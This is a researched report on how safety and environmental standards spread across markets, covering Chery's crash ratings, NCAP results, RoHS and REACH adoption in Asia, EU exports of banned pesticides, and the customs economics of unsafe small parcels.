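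Even star ratings from the same programme become harder to compare over time. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that its 2026 rules are its largest revision since 2009, and a car that earned five stars in 2025 might not earn five now. Comparing equipment is therefore the most reliable way to compare the Tiggo 7 across countries. Chery fits curtain airbags to every version in Australia and charges extra for them in South Africa.

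### Chery's reply

Before the South African result came out, Chery had been advertising better results. It promoted the hybrid Tiggo 7 CSH with its European stars, as in New Era's *Euro NCAP awards Chery Tiggo 7 CSH five-star safety rating*. In 2025 it had also crashed two of its larger Tiggo 9s into each other in Johannesburg with a 50% overlap. Dealerfloor's *Tiggo 9 passes Africa's first dual-vehicle collision test* quoted the company as saying that South Africans deserve "proof, not promises". Global NCAP does not recognise such demonstrations and criticised Chery for misleading buyers with results from other markets. Bobby Ramagwede, head of the Automobile Association, called the crash unsafe and said the publicity left out the weaknesses of the entry-level models.

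Chery responded to the airbag issue in May 2026, at another crash demonstration in Beijing, where a senior representative said that all Chery products would from then on have at least six airbags (Мишуков, 2026, *Chery Tiggo 7 / May 2026 / In-Image Max*). Chery has also launched a more expensive South African version, the Tiggo 7 Executive, at just under R460,000, with seven airbags, including full-length curtains, and automatic emergency braking. But Chery South Africa presents these as upgrades over the Prime, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that covers every car.

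In October 2026 Latin NCAP gave the Chery Tiggo 2 no stars. The car had four airbags but scored 0% for both adults and children (Putra, 2026, *Punya 4 Airbag, Chery Tiggo 2 Justru Dapat Nol Bintang*). *Decepciona con 0 estrellas* (24 Horas, 2026) reported that the test also revealed a fire risk to occupants and rescuers, and that the car is one of the best-selling models in Chile. The tested car may have left the factory before the May promise, so the result doesn't prove that Chery broke it, but it does show what Chery was still selling in the region. *Chinese car recall debacle pops the Chery* (Ramagwede, 2026) covers a recall of more than 23,000 Chery and Omoda vehicles in South Africa.

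### Other Chinese cars, from no stars to five

A Chinese car can score well in crash tests outside the strictest markets. In 2024 the Dolphin Plus, made by BYD, China's biggest maker of electric cars, became the first Chinese car to earn five stars from Latin NCAP, with 93% for both adult and child protection. It had seven airbags and driver assistance as standard. Global NCAP's *BYD Dolphin Plus* (2024) reports that BYD requested the test, that the car was then on sale only in Brazil, and that the result covers no other BYD model. A maker is more likely to volunteer a car that it expects to do well, so the result is weak evidence of how safe BYD's other models are.

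The Neta V, a small electric car on sale in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brunei, scored 28.55 of 100 points with ASEAN NCAP and got no stars. Its seatbelts lacked pre-tensioners, which tighten the belt at the start of a crash, and load limiters, which let it give slightly before it injures the chest. No version offered advanced driver assistance, according to TheAutoPH's *This Chinese crossover just scored zero stars from the ASEAN NCAP*.

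Cars with weak crash protection are also sold in markets with strict standards. In October 2025 the Dongfeng Box, a cheap electric hatchback, earned three stars from Euro NCAP. Euro NCAP reported that several spot welds in the car's body failed in the frontal test, the driver's head reached the steering wheel through an underinflated airbag, and the doors stayed locked after the crash. The Box could still be sold in Europe because it met the legal requirements, which do not include passing Euro NCAP's tests.

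It was an exception, though. All five cars that got five stars in Europe's July 2025 round came from Chinese-controlled brands. In November, Euro NCAP published results for 23 cars. All four Chinese cars got five stars, while some BMW and Volkswagen models got four. The Leapmotor B10, a compact electric car, scored 93% for both adult and child protection, according to *The Safest Cars On Sale In Europe Now Are Chinese EVs* (Nedelea, 2025). Three more Chinese cars earned five stars in September under the tougher 2026 rules (Euro NCAP, 2026).

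High scores are now normal in Europe across carmakers. Euro NCAP (2026) reports that 98% of the 108 cars it assessed in 2025 got at least four stars. Only about two cars got fewer, and the Dongfeng Box and the Volkswagen T-Cross, which also got three stars in October, would account for both.

### What a European version costs

The Chinese cars that do so well in Europe differ somewhat from the versions sold in China. Representatives of several Chinese carmakers told Nedelea that the European versions have many improvements, which raise prices on top of tariffs, but they gave no figures. BYD also made extensive changes to the Dolphin Surf, its small electric hatchback, for Europe. A BYD representative said the company made them just to reach four stars, and the car got five, according to Inside China Auto's *firefly Gets Highest Adult Occupant Score in EuroNCAP* (2025).

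Without a figure for the extra cost per car, outsiders cannot calculate how many sales a second version needs to pay for itself. The car's price gives a loose upper limit on that cost. The Geely E2, China's best-selling vehicle in 2025, sells in Europe for €19,490 and has five stars under the 2026 rules, according to New Atlas' *Chinese EVs earn 5 stars in safety tests tougher than America’s NHTSA*. Even with the European changes, this small car is still at the cheap end of the market.

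Some carmakers design for several strict markets at once. Firefly, a small-car brand of the Chinese company Nio, told Inside China Auto that it had worked to exceed the five-star requirements in China, Europe and the United States. Its car then earned an adult score of 96%, the highest in Euro NCAP's history. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a safety standard spreading through the product. But a new brand like Firefly needs good scores to win buyers' trust, and it has less reason to spend money on safety where no one publishes scores.

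### Low ratings are not a Chinese pattern

The South African campaign that tested the Tiggo also gave low ratings to Korean and Japanese cars. The Hyundai Grand i10 got no stars because it had an unstable body and no standard head protection, and the Toyota Corolla Cross got two, largely because it lacked the same airbags (van de Putte, 2026, *Chery Tiggo 7 Pro achieves just two stars in Global NCAP*). Later in 2026, according to Global NCAP, the Kia Sonet got one star, the Chinese Haval Jolion two and the outgoing Toyota Starlet none, while a newer Starlet got four. Both Chinese cars got two stars, and the five Japanese and Korean cars got zero, zero, one, two and four. Seven results are too few to rank countries, but there is no sign in them that Chinese makers do worse.

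In Latin America, Chinese cars score both high and low in crash tests. At the low end, the Great Wall Wingle 5 pickup scored 9% for adults and the JAC E-JS1, a small electric car, scored 0%. The Fiat Argo scored 24%, the Renault Duster 29% and the Citroën C3 31%, all with two airbags, and the Kia Picanto also scored 0%, according to Latin NCAP's *Complete results from 2020*. Fiat, Renault and Citroën sell these cars in a region where buyers and governments demand less safety.

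American cars have also rated poorly in Europe. Euro NCAP gave the Ford Mustang two stars in 2017 and the Jeep Wrangler one in 2018. The United States is a rich country with its own crash rules, so a poor rating abroad can also mean that a maker designed the car around its home market's tests. A European brand can also leave safety equipment off the basic car in Europe. The Cupra Raval, from the Volkswagen group, got four stars in September 2026 and five with an optional safety pack. Burnett (2026) explained in *Three Chinese EVs score five stars in latest Euro NCAP test* that the car scored 91% for crash protection and lost the fifth star over driver-assistance equipment.

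### Ratings in place of law

If makers of every nationality adjust their cars to market demands, a public rating might raise those demands without new legislation. The best before-and-after figures come from Latin America. The table shows how the adult protection scores of three models changed as their makers modified the cars, with the number of airbags in brackets.

| Model | First result | Second result | Third result |
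|---|---|---|---|
| Kia Sportage | 48% (2) | 82% (6) | 90% (6) |
| Hyundai Tucson | 51% (2) | 82% (6) | 84% (6) |
| Suzuki Baleno | 20% (2) | 45% (2) | 82% (6) |

Between the Baleno's last two tests, its adult score nearly doubled while its scores for children, pedestrians and driver assistance stayed exactly the same, so the four extra airbags must account for most or all of the gain. Makers volunteered for four of the five tests of six-airbag cars in the table, which suggests that they wanted the better rating but does not prove that they added the airbags to get it.

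Minimum legal requirements changed over the same years. Brazil has required two front airbags in new cars since 2014, and many of the low-scoring cars have just those two. Some makers apparently fitted only what the law required until a test embarrassed them or a rival offered more. India made frontal and side crash tests compulsory for new models in 2017, three years after Global NCAP began testing Indian cars. Global NCAP credits its tests with helping to improve cars in India and Africa, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the new laws. Its clearest Indian example is the Maruti Suzuki Celerio, a cheap hatchback whose rating it reported had risen to three stars once six airbags became standard.

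Carmakers can also reverse voluntary safety improvements. When the Yaris and Yaris Cross got two stars in 2025, Alejandro Furas, who runs Latin NCAP, said that Toyota had once led the region on safety but had since relaxed its internal standards. Toyota had volunteered both cars for testing. No law required it to match competitors such as Volkswagen, which fits automatic emergency braking to the Tiguan in every market.

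A rating also helps only if buyers see the one for the version they are buying. Latin NCAP has asked governments to make star labels compulsory, both when BYD succeeded in its tests and when Toyota failed. It rates the most basic version of each model, so with a compulsory label, buyers of the cheap version would see that version's stars. In South Africa, Chery's publicity could show European stars to people shopping for a car without curtain airbags.

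Africa has no rating programme, and Global NCAP tests only a few of the models sold there. The Automobile Association wants an African programme and stronger rules, and argues that no car should be sold in South Africa without side head protection for front and rear seats. Europe introduced frontal and side crash-test laws in 1996, and the first Euro NCAP results followed a year later. Legal minimum standards in South Africa would apply to the entry-level Tiggo whether or not a rating programme had tested it.

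## Hazardous substances in chemicals and electronics

Electronics makers have less control over what goes into their products than carmakers, which can decide for each country whether to fit curtain airbags. Electronics makers buy most of their parts from suppliers that serve many other customers. Partly for this reason, a European limit on toxic metals changed electronics far beyond Europe, while European rules on bulk chemicals had much less effect abroad.

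The limit on metals comes from the Restriction of Hazardous Substances directive, or RoHS, which took effect in the European Union in July 2006. It first covered six substances in electrical and electronic goods: lead, mercury, cadmium, a toxic form of chromium and two groups of flame retardants. Each may make up at most 0.1% by weight of any separate material in a product, or 0.01% for cadmium, so a few drops of leaded solder can make a whole television illegal. In 2015 the EU added four phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. The directive mainly protects recycling workers and the places where people dump old equipment. Buyers have little reason to pay more for lead-free solder, as with a better catalytic converter, because it doesn't benefit them directly.

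REACH, the Union's regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, followed in June 2007 and is much broader. It applies to products of all kinds and regulates more than 1,500 substances, according to Yang and Otsuki (2017) in *Product-Related Environmental Regulation, Innovation, and Competitiveness*. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. The Union can then restrict the most dangerous chemicals or allow their use only with special permission.

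### How RoHS reached China

The European Union adopted RoHS in 2003, giving manufacturers about three years to prepare. China's electronics factories sold heavily to Europe, where customers would soon be unable to accept goods that exceeded the directive's limits. In *Hazardous Substances in Electronics*, Biedenkopf (2012) used interviews to trace China's response and concluded that the directive both triggered the Chinese rule and shaped its content.

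Biedenkopf found that Chinese policymakers wanted to keep their industry competitive abroad and to emulate Europe for its own sake, and that discarded electronics were causing growing pollution in China. Because of the pollution, China might have limited these substances eventually even without exports to protect, so we cannot tell from her account how much trade mattered. But China issued its first rule in February 2006, four months before the European limits took effect, which suggests that Europe mattered a great deal.

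The Chinese rule came into force in March 2007 and was weaker than the European one. It covered only "electronic information products", such as computers and phones. Makers had to label goods that contained the six substances, but the limits were binding only for goods on an official list, and the government did not publish the first list until 2018. Biedenkopf attributes much of the difference from Europe to the limited capacity of China's economy, administration and legal system at the time. She also expected the two sets of rules to converge as Chinese officials learned from Europe's experience, and this has largely happened.

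In 2016 the government replaced the rule with one covering nearly all electrical and electronic products. The 2018 list then applied the limits to 12 product types, including printers and copiers. Since November 2019, suppliers of listed products have had to complete a conformity assessment, either by obtaining a certificate from an official body or by declaring compliance themselves and uploading a supporting report to a government website.

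According to ChemLinked's *China RoHS Legal Framework*, the latest changes bring China's rules even closer to Europe's. China added the four phthalates to its voluntary standard in January 2026, nearly eleven years after the EU added them to its own list. A mandatory standard will replace the voluntary one in August 2027. In May 2026 the government published a new list of 33 product types, 23 of them new, and revised its exemptions to match recent European ones. The new product types have until August 2027 to comply. Goods not on the list will still need only a label.

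For most of this period, Chinese law had little effect on how much lead factories used. ChemLinked, a consultancy on chemical rules, says that industry practice and supply-chain pressure drove compliance more than enforcement did. It gives no compliance rates, but the twelve years without a list support its judgement. A European importer is liable for the televisions it sells, so it demands proof of compliance from the assembler, which demands it from its circuit board and cable suppliers. The European rule therefore reached Chinese factories through their customers before Chinese law caught up.

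### Two reasons to copy a foreign rule

The Chinese rule exempts goods made only for export, which must meet the destination's rules instead. Exporters therefore did not need a Chinese law to sell in Europe, and China's reasons for having one lay partly in its home market. *Impact of Product-related Environmental Regulations (PRERs) on Policies in Asia* (Michida, 2013), a brief for Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, identified two motives behind the Asian versions of RoHS. Japan introduced its version in July 2006, followed by China in 2007, South Korea in 2008, Thailand in 2009 and Vietnam in 2012.

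Governments' first motive is to keep their exporters' access to strict markets. If a government sets similar requirements at home, more local suppliers make compliant parts, and exporters can find them more easily. Smaller firms also learn from a national standard what foreign buyers expect. Michida gives Japan and Thailand as examples of governments that wanted to help their exporters in this way.

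The second motive is to keep out goods that other countries have rejected. Suppose a factory has a warehouse full of speakers with leaded solder when the European limit takes effect. Rather than scrap them and lose their whole cost, the factory will sell them at a discount in a country without a limit. Each country that adopts the limit leaves fewer places for such goods to go, which increases the pressure on the remaining countries to adopt it too. Michida names China and South Korea as countries that set rules to keep out non-compliant products.

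The diversion motive matters for countries that import a product but do not make it, like those that had no carmakers to ask for exhaust limits. Any country can receive diverted goods, including unsafe chargers and batteries, so this motive doesn't depend on having exporters, though it does depend on being able to find such goods at the border. Michida does not measure how much diversion took place, and her two examples are both major electronics producers, so the motive remains untested in countries that only import.

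Copying also has a drawback when each government changes the rule slightly. A phone assembled in Vietnam may contain parts from several Asian countries, and all of them have to comply. Michida warns that differing national versions can make exporting harder for small firms, the opposite of what the governments intended.

### What firms in Malaysia and Vietnam did

Yang and Otsuki used surveys by the same institute to see how firms responded to the two European laws. The institute surveyed 1,055 firms across Vietnam in the winter of 2011–12 and 370 firms in the Malaysian state of Penang a year later, asking whether they could meet each law.

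| | Malaysia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Firms surveyed | 370 | 1,055 |
| Of these, makers of electronics or electrical equipment | 49 | 40 |
| Could meet RoHS, among firms that answered | 81% of 152 | 88% of 112 |
| Could meet REACH, among firms that answered | 70% of 127 | 87% of 126 |
| Could meet RoHS, as a share of all firms surveyed | 33% | 9% |
| Could meet REACH, as a share of all firms surveyed | 24% | 10% |

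The high rates among firms that answered probably overstate compliance, because a firm that fails a rule may prefer not to say so. The low rates for all firms probably understate it, because the Vietnamese sample, for example, includes 270 clothing makers and 99 food producers, for which limits on lead in electronics are mostly irrelevant. The true rate among firms that needed to comply lies between the two. About 60% of the firms that complied took less than a year, and more than 90% took three years or less.

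Firms met RoHS mainly by buying different inputs. Those that complied were more likely to have changed their materials or parts, but Yang and Otsuki found no sign that they spent more on research and development. Because it had only six substances to avoid, a firm could replace the forbidden material with a legal one.

REACH showed the reverse pattern. It had no detectable link with changes in inputs, but firms that met it spent much more on R&D. Yang and Otsuki describe the difference as 95% to 122%, but their equation uses the logarithm of spending, so the coefficients imply that these firms spent about 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as similar firms that did not meet REACH. A gap that large suggests that some of the causation runs the other way, with research-heavy firms finding it easier to comply. The two explanations are hard to separate because the surveys record each firm only once. Only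 168 of the 1,425 firms reported their R&D spending.

Yang and Otsuki estimate that the extra research encouraged by REACH is associated with a productivity gain of roughly 0.35 on their logarithmic scale, but that meeting REACH is itself associated with a loss of 0.34 to 0.47. The two roughly cancel out, and the second estimate comes from just 49 firms. Their results therefore support only part of their conclusion that REACH raised productivity by encouraging research.

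Neither law had a detectable effect on firms' prices. Firms that complied kept their access to European customers but gained little else, which fits Vogel's account of why exporters adapt. The evidence suggests that suppliers can often meet a narrow rule quickly and without inventing anything, but it does not show that strict foreign rules make suppliers better or richer.

### REACH and American chemicals law

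REACH has had some influence on laws elsewhere. Yang and Otsuki count China's rules on new chemicals and Japan's Chemical Substances Control Law as Asian versions of REACH, although the Japanese law dates from 1973, so REACH could have influenced only its later amendments. In the United States, campaigners for a stricter chemicals law pointed to REACH as a model, but Congress did not adopt its central feature.

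REACH puts the burden of proof on companies, which must supply safety data if they want to sell a chemical in quantity. The American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency could show that one posed an unreasonable risk, and the agency often lacked the data to do so. In 2010 and 2011 Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced bills that would have required companies to supply data and show that their chemicals were safe, but neither became law. In 2016 Congress passed a reform named after Lautenberg that requires the agency to review existing chemicals in order of priority, but the agency still has to establish the risk.

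American chemical companies that sold to Europe had to pay for REACH registration, but they pushed only weakly for the same burden on rivals at home. This is partly because the American market is about as large as the European one, so it did not meet Vogel and Kagan's condition that the strict market be large compared with the exporters' own. Registration also leaves the chemical unchanged, so a company that has filed its data in Europe can sell the same substance in America under American rules. The benefit to America is information, since the European Chemicals Agency publishes much of the data.

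### Pesticides banned at home and sold abroad

Much of the pesticide Europe exports is illegal on its own farms, because the European Union bans the use of some pesticides but lets factories keep making them for foreign customers. Greenpeace's investigative unit Unearthed and the Swiss campaign group Public Eye collected nearly 2,000 of the export notices that companies must file before they ship these chemicals. Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025) reports that companies planned to export 122,000 tonnes in 2024, compared with 81,600 tonnes in 2018. The number of banned chemicals in these planned shipments rose from 41 to 75.

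Britain was still an EU member in 2018 and accounted for nearly 40% of that year's exports of banned pesticides. Excluding Britain, the EU's exports more than doubled, according to Public Eye's *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Banned in Europe, Deadly Everywhere* (2026) counts 93 destination countries in 2024, about three-quarters of them poorer countries.

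The tonnages are companies' estimates before shipping, and one large company told Unearthed that it had exported far less than its notices allowed. Most of them also include the weight of whole mixtures, not just the banned ingredient. More importantly, the rise came mainly from new European bans. The EU banned mancozeb, a fungicide that can harm fertility and unborn children, at the end of 2020, so the count includes a mancozeb shipment from 2024 but not the same shipment from 2018. The figures show a widening gap between what Europe allows at home and what it sells abroad, but they don't show that foreign farms receive more dangerous chemicals than before.

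Companies argue that a European ban does not prove that a product is unsafe elsewhere, and that farmers in other climates face different pests. Syngenta, a Swiss-based pesticide maker, said each country should make its own decision. This argument is strongest for the 42% of the tonnage that went to richer countries. The United States and Canada, for example, import glufosinate, a weedkiller that the EU banned in 2018, and have regulators able to judge it. The argument is weaker where governments have few inspectors and workers have little power to refuse a task.

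Cyanamide, which makes vines bud earlier, illustrates the weaker case. The European Union banned its use on farms in 2008 because of the danger to workers who spray it. In 2024 the German manufacturer Alzchem gave notice that it would export 6,700 tonnes, almost two-thirds of it to low- and middle-income countries. The company said that its local partners train users and that it supplies free protective equipment. Farmworkers in South Africa's Western Cape told Unearthed that nobody had trained them, and one said that she got a rash despite wearing the equipment. These individual accounts do not show how common such injuries are.

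### Export bans and their gaps

In 2020 the European Commission promised to stop companies from producing banned hazardous chemicals for export. By September 2025 it had not proposed a law, and Euronews' *EU exports of banned pesticides surge despite Brussels' pledge to stop* (2026) shows that the issue was still unresolved in December 2026. Some member states acted alone. France's ban took effect in 2022 but covered only finished pesticides, so companies could still export the undiluted chemicals for mixing abroad. French authorities approved about 5,400 tonnes of such exports in 2024. A second law, due to take effect in 2026, extends the ban to the undiluted chemicals.

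Belgium's ban has applied since 28 May 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Belgium* (2023), a record of trade measures. Belgium's health ministry, SPF Santé publique (2023), explained that the ban is based on a list of substances that Belgian companies have exported in recent years, which the government must update at least every two years.

National export bans are easy to avoid inside a customs union. A company can move its product from Belgium to a member state without a ban and export it from there, because the product does not legally count as an export until it leaves the EU. Denmark's environment ministry told Unearthed that companies had already circumvented national bans this way. An EU-wide ban would close this route, though a multinational might then move production outside Europe.

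### Why electronics changed and pesticides did not

Much of the contrast depends on whether making one version costs less than making two. A maker of capacitors, small parts found in almost every circuit, sells to hundreds of assemblers and often cannot know which finished products will end up in Europe. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving out the restricted substances adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each capacitor and that the maker sells 200 million a year for goods bound for lax markets. Making all of them to the European limit costs an extra $200,000 a year. Running a separate line for the cheaper version, keeping the two stocks apart and fixing occasional mix-ups could easily cost more. The maker therefore drops the restricted substances from all its capacitors, including those in radios sold in countries with no limit.

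A pesticide company, like a carmaker choosing a catalytic converter, knows which country each product is for, because it must register the pesticide and print a label for that market. It also does not need to develop a second version to sell outside Europe. The old product already has a factory and customers, and a European ban on its use removes only the European buyers. To sell only what Europe allows, the company would have to give up its other sales or persuade farmers elsewhere to switch to a substitute that may cost more or work less well.

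The language model in a talking toy is like the capacitor in that a toymaker may buy it from a supplier with many customers. If the supplier builds a safeguard into the model, every toy that uses the model has it, including toys for countries with no rules. The toy is more like the pesticide if each toymaker can switch the safeguard off.

The EU may have found a way to influence pesticide use abroad by regulating food. It has passed a law against importing food with more than the lowest detectable traces of thiamethoxam and clothianidin, two insecticides that harm bees. The law will give Brazilian farmers who want to sell to Europe a reason to stop spraying them, even if Brazilian law allows it, but farmers who sell only at home can go on using them. European companies gave notice in 2024 that they planned to export about 4,600 tonnes of products containing the two chemicals, mainly to Ukraine,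 Russia and Brazil.

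## Small parcels and lithium batteries

RoHS reached Chinese factories largely through European importers, but many goods now reach European homes without an importer. A shopper orders a charger or a toy on a platform such as Temu, Shein or AliExpress, and a seller in China posts it directly to the shopper. The European Union received 2.3 billion low-value parcels in 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *China tops refusal list as low-value imports rise*, and 5.8 billion in 2025, according to EU Reporter's *Protein powder, sunglasses, moisturiser* (2026). A charger sent this way must meet the same product standard as one sold in a shop, but customs officers almost never look at it.

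### Who answers for a parcel

When a European retailer buys a container of toys from China, the retailer is the importer. Under EU law, it must make sure that the maker has done the conformity assessment, and the authorities can fine it or order a recall if the toys are dangerous. When a seller posts one toy directly to a parent in Lyon, the customs system puts the responsibility on the consumer and the carrier, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). But the parent has never seen a technical file, and the carrier doesn't open the box.

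The maker still breaks the law by shipping an unsafe toy, but a French inspector has little power over a workshop in Shenzhen. Since 2021, EU law has also required goods such as toys and electronics to have a responsible person or company in the EU, whose name and address must appear on the product or its packaging. An inspector can notice a missing address only after opening the parcel. The platforms present themselves as marketplaces for independent sellers. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, they must remove illegal products once they learn of them, but they are not generally liable for everything sellers list.

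### Twenty thousand toys and gadgets

Between April and June 2025, EU customs officers checked 20,000 toys and small electronic devices that sellers outside the EU had sent directly to buyers. More than half broke EU rules. Laboratories tested a selection of the items for safety and found that 84% were dangerous.

Neither figure is an estimate for all imports, because the checks were part of a priority control area, the customs term for an operation that concentrates on goods officials already regard as risky. Such goods, like a baby's rattle, have more ways to fail a safety rule than a dress or a phone case does. The choice of sellers was fairly representative, since the checks centred on Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon, which send more than 90% of the small parcels entering the EU, according to Stieffatre in *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*.

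"Non-compliant" is also a much wider category than "dangerous", since a charger with a faulty label may still be electrically safe. In Austria, the main problems were missing CE markings, inadequate warnings and labels in the wrong language, according to BAVG's *Europaweite Zoll-Kontrollaktion zu Spielzeugimporten aus Drittstaaten*. SPF Economie's *Près de 39 000 signalements de consommateurs en 2025* reports that Belgian officials inspected 558 electrical products from Temu, AliExpress and Shein in 2025 and found only two fully in order in an administrative check.

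The 84% is the share of dangerous items among those sent to a laboratory, and inspectors have good reason to send the ones that look suspicious. Suppose laboratories tested 2,000 of the 20,000 items, a hypothetical number. They would have found 1,680 dangerous ones. The share of dangerous items among all 20,000 could then be anywhere from 8.4%, if every untested item was safe, to 98.4%, if every untested item was dangerous.

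Customs ran a second round from October to December 2025 and checked 11,338 cosmetics, food supplements and pieces of protective equipment, such as bike helmets. About 65% of the cosmetics and 60% of the protective equipment broke the rules, again often because of problems with their labels or documents. Most of the non-compliant cosmetics and helmets came from China, but slightly more of the non-compliant food supplements came from the United States than from China. Direct selling is part of the problem, whatever the country of origin.

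Even a random sample can give a misleading failure rate if the buyer chooses the categories. A Belgian consumer group bought 27 children's products, 27 USB chargers and 27 pieces of jewellery from Temu, picked at random within each category. According to Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on TEMU and Shein* (2025), 26 of the children's products and 26 of the chargers failed, but all the jewellery passed. The overall failure rate was 64%, but only because each category supplied a third of the sample. If children's products and chargers made up a tenth of Temu's sales and everything else passed as the jewellery did, the rate would be just under 10%.

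### The French tests

France's consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, tested more than 600 products from seven foreign platforms in 2025. Van Campenhout (2026) reported for Reuters that 75% broke EU rules and 46% were also dangerous. Every electrical appliance failed, and inspectors judged nearly three-quarters of these dangerous because of the risk of shock or fire. The platforms withdrew more than 100,000 units as a result, according to Simon Associés' *Lettre de la Consommation mai 2026* (2026).

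The DGCCRF warned against applying these percentages to everything the platforms sell, because it had concentrated on high-risk categories. Its annual report, *Rapport d'activité 2025*, shows how much the choice of products affects the results. The table gives the share of non-food samples that the authority's laboratories judged dangerous.

| Year | Online samples | Dangerous | Share dangerous online | Share dangerous among all other samples |
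|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 159 | 41 | 26% | 19% |
| 2024 | 192 | 94 | 49% | 22% |
| 2025 | 820 | 303 | 37% | 20% |

The online share nearly doubled in one year and then fell by a quarter in the next. Online goods are unlikely to have changed that quickly, and the sample was small in the first two years. In the same report, a French minister attributes the rise since 2023 to better targeting of sensitive products such as toys and electrical goods. (The 37% covers all online samples and the 46% only the campaign on the seven platforms, so they need not match.)

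Comparing online goods with other samples is more informative than either percentage alone, because inspectors also target risky goods in shops and warehouses. The share there has stayed close to a fifth. Online goods did worse in all three years, which suggests that they are more dangerous, though inspectors may target them more selectively.

### Sixty-five checks per million

Customs refused an average of 13 items per million in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Stronger customs controls and cooperation on product compliance needed* (2025). In July 2026 the Commission reported that the rate had fallen to 9.7 per million in 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* reports that the rate of checks also fell, from 203 per million items in 2022 to 82 in 2024 and 65 in 2025, or about one item in 15,000.

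Customs officers carried out 387,588 checks in 2025, about a quarter more than the roughly 305,000 that the check rate implies for 2022. But the number of items rose from 1.5 billion to nearly 6 billion over the same period, so the checks covered a much smaller share.

The refusal rate is a poor measure of how many imports are unsafe, because customs can refuse only what it checks. If just 1% of imports broke the rules, far below any figure from the targeted tests, 10,000 items in every million would be illegal, and customs would stop about one in a thousand of them. Customs catches even fewer small parcels, detecting only 1.2 non-compliant ones per million in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European customs overwhelmed by unprecedented influx of small non-compliant parcels*.

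Routine checks also give a different failure rate from the special operation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *By 2025, 97 per cent of parcels in the European Union* reports that customs refused 15% of the items checked in 2025 and found no sign of a problem with just under 182,000, or 47%. Officers held the rest for further examination and eventually released most of them. The article also reports that the countries best at finding non-compliant products did so at 384 times the rate of the worst. Goods that clear customs in one member state can move freely to all the others, so a seller can send parcels through the country with the weakest checks.

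Once a dangerous product is on the market, national authorities warn each other through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026) reports a record 4,671 alerts in 2025, up 13%, and takes the rise as a sign that the system is working better. The increase could equally reflect a larger number of dangerous goods.

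### What breaking the rules costs a seller

A seller weighs the saving from ignoring a rule against the expected loss from getting caught. Let *s* be the saving per unit, *p* the chance that customs inspects a unit, and *L* the seller's loss from an inspection. Ignoring the rule pays when *s* is greater than *p* × *L*.

Suppose that a safe toy costs €2 more to make than an unsafe one, and that the seller loses €15 on the toy, postage and refund when customs stops a parcel. With 65 inspections per million, the expected loss is €15 × 0.000065, or about a tenth of a cent per toy. A seller who posts 100,000 unsafe toys saves €200,000 and loses about €100 in total on six or seven stopped parcels. These figures overstate the seller's risk, because they assume that every inspection reveals the fault and that officers check small parcels as often as other goods.

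More inspections alone could not change the result. Customs would have to inspect 13% of the toys to raise the seller's expected loss to €2. Applying that rate to everything that entered the Union in 2025 would have meant almost 800 million checks instead of 388,000. At the present inspection rate, the seller would have to lose about €31,000 for each parcel caught to face the same expected loss.

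A loss of that size is possible if one bad parcel has consequences for all the others. The chance that customs inspects at least one of *n* identical parcels is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Identical parcels sent | Chance that customs inspects at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% |

If the first refusal led the platform to remove the toy from sale and withhold the seller's earnings, a large seller would almost certainly be penalized for sending unsafe goods, even without more inspectors. The seller could respond by splitting the sales among a hundred accounts with 1,000 toys each, so the platform would have to find and remove identical products from every account.

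When the Belgian group reported its test results, Shein removed the reported products within days and warned customers who had bought the contaminated necklaces and some of the chargers. Temu replied after several weeks that it had removed the products or was doing so. Neither platform took down similar products that could pose the same risks. When the group complained as an ordinary customer, for instance about a missing CE marking, both platforms sent standard replies and took no action.

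### Duties on small parcels

Until 2025 the United States let in parcels worth up to $800 free of duty. Many Chinese companies that ignored good manufacturing practice used this exemption to reach American homes directly, according to USCC's *Unsafe and Unregulated Chinese Consumer Goods* (2024), a report by a commission that advises Congress. The United States ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for other countries that August. Annual totals show little sign that sellers then diverted their parcels to Europe. The number of parcels entering the EU doubled in 2024 but grew by about a quarter in 2025.

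The EU followed in July 2026 with a flat duty of €3 per item on goods worth less than €150, a move that DW's *EU Slaps €3 Duty On Low-Value Imported Packages* (2026) compared to the American one. In November it added a €2 handling fee. Small-parcel imports fell by 60% over three months, according to Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026). Lea Auffret of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, cited estimates of 30% to 70% in Anadolu's *Cheap no more*.

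A duty is the same whether or not a toy is safe, so making an unsafe one still saves €2. The duty can raise the inspection rate by reducing the number of parcels. If imports fall by 60% and customs does as many checks as before, the rate rises from 65 to about 160 per million, still below the 2022 level. The duty raised €224 million in seven weeks at Belgium's main entry point, according to The Irish Times' *EU’s small parcel fee targeting Chinese goods leads to drop in imports* (2026). At €3 each, that is still about 1.5 million items a day, of which customs would inspect about 100 at the 2025 rate.

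The duty works partly by keeping out cheap goods of every kind, good or bad. Juozas Kaziukenas, an e-commerce analyst, told Anadolu that its main aim was to remove the platforms' price advantage and that customers ultimately pay it. Temu lists it as a separate charge, while Shein raised its prices.

The duty may do more for safety by changing how goods travel. The platforms have been building up stock in European warehouses, and Shein opened a large hub near Wroclaw in Poland in 2025. Sellers who import in bulk to such warehouses may also pay a lower handling fee, according to King & Spalding's *Council and Parliament Agree on EU Customs Reform*. Auffret pointed out that 20,000 identical products in one container are much easier to control than 20,000 parcels with different contents.

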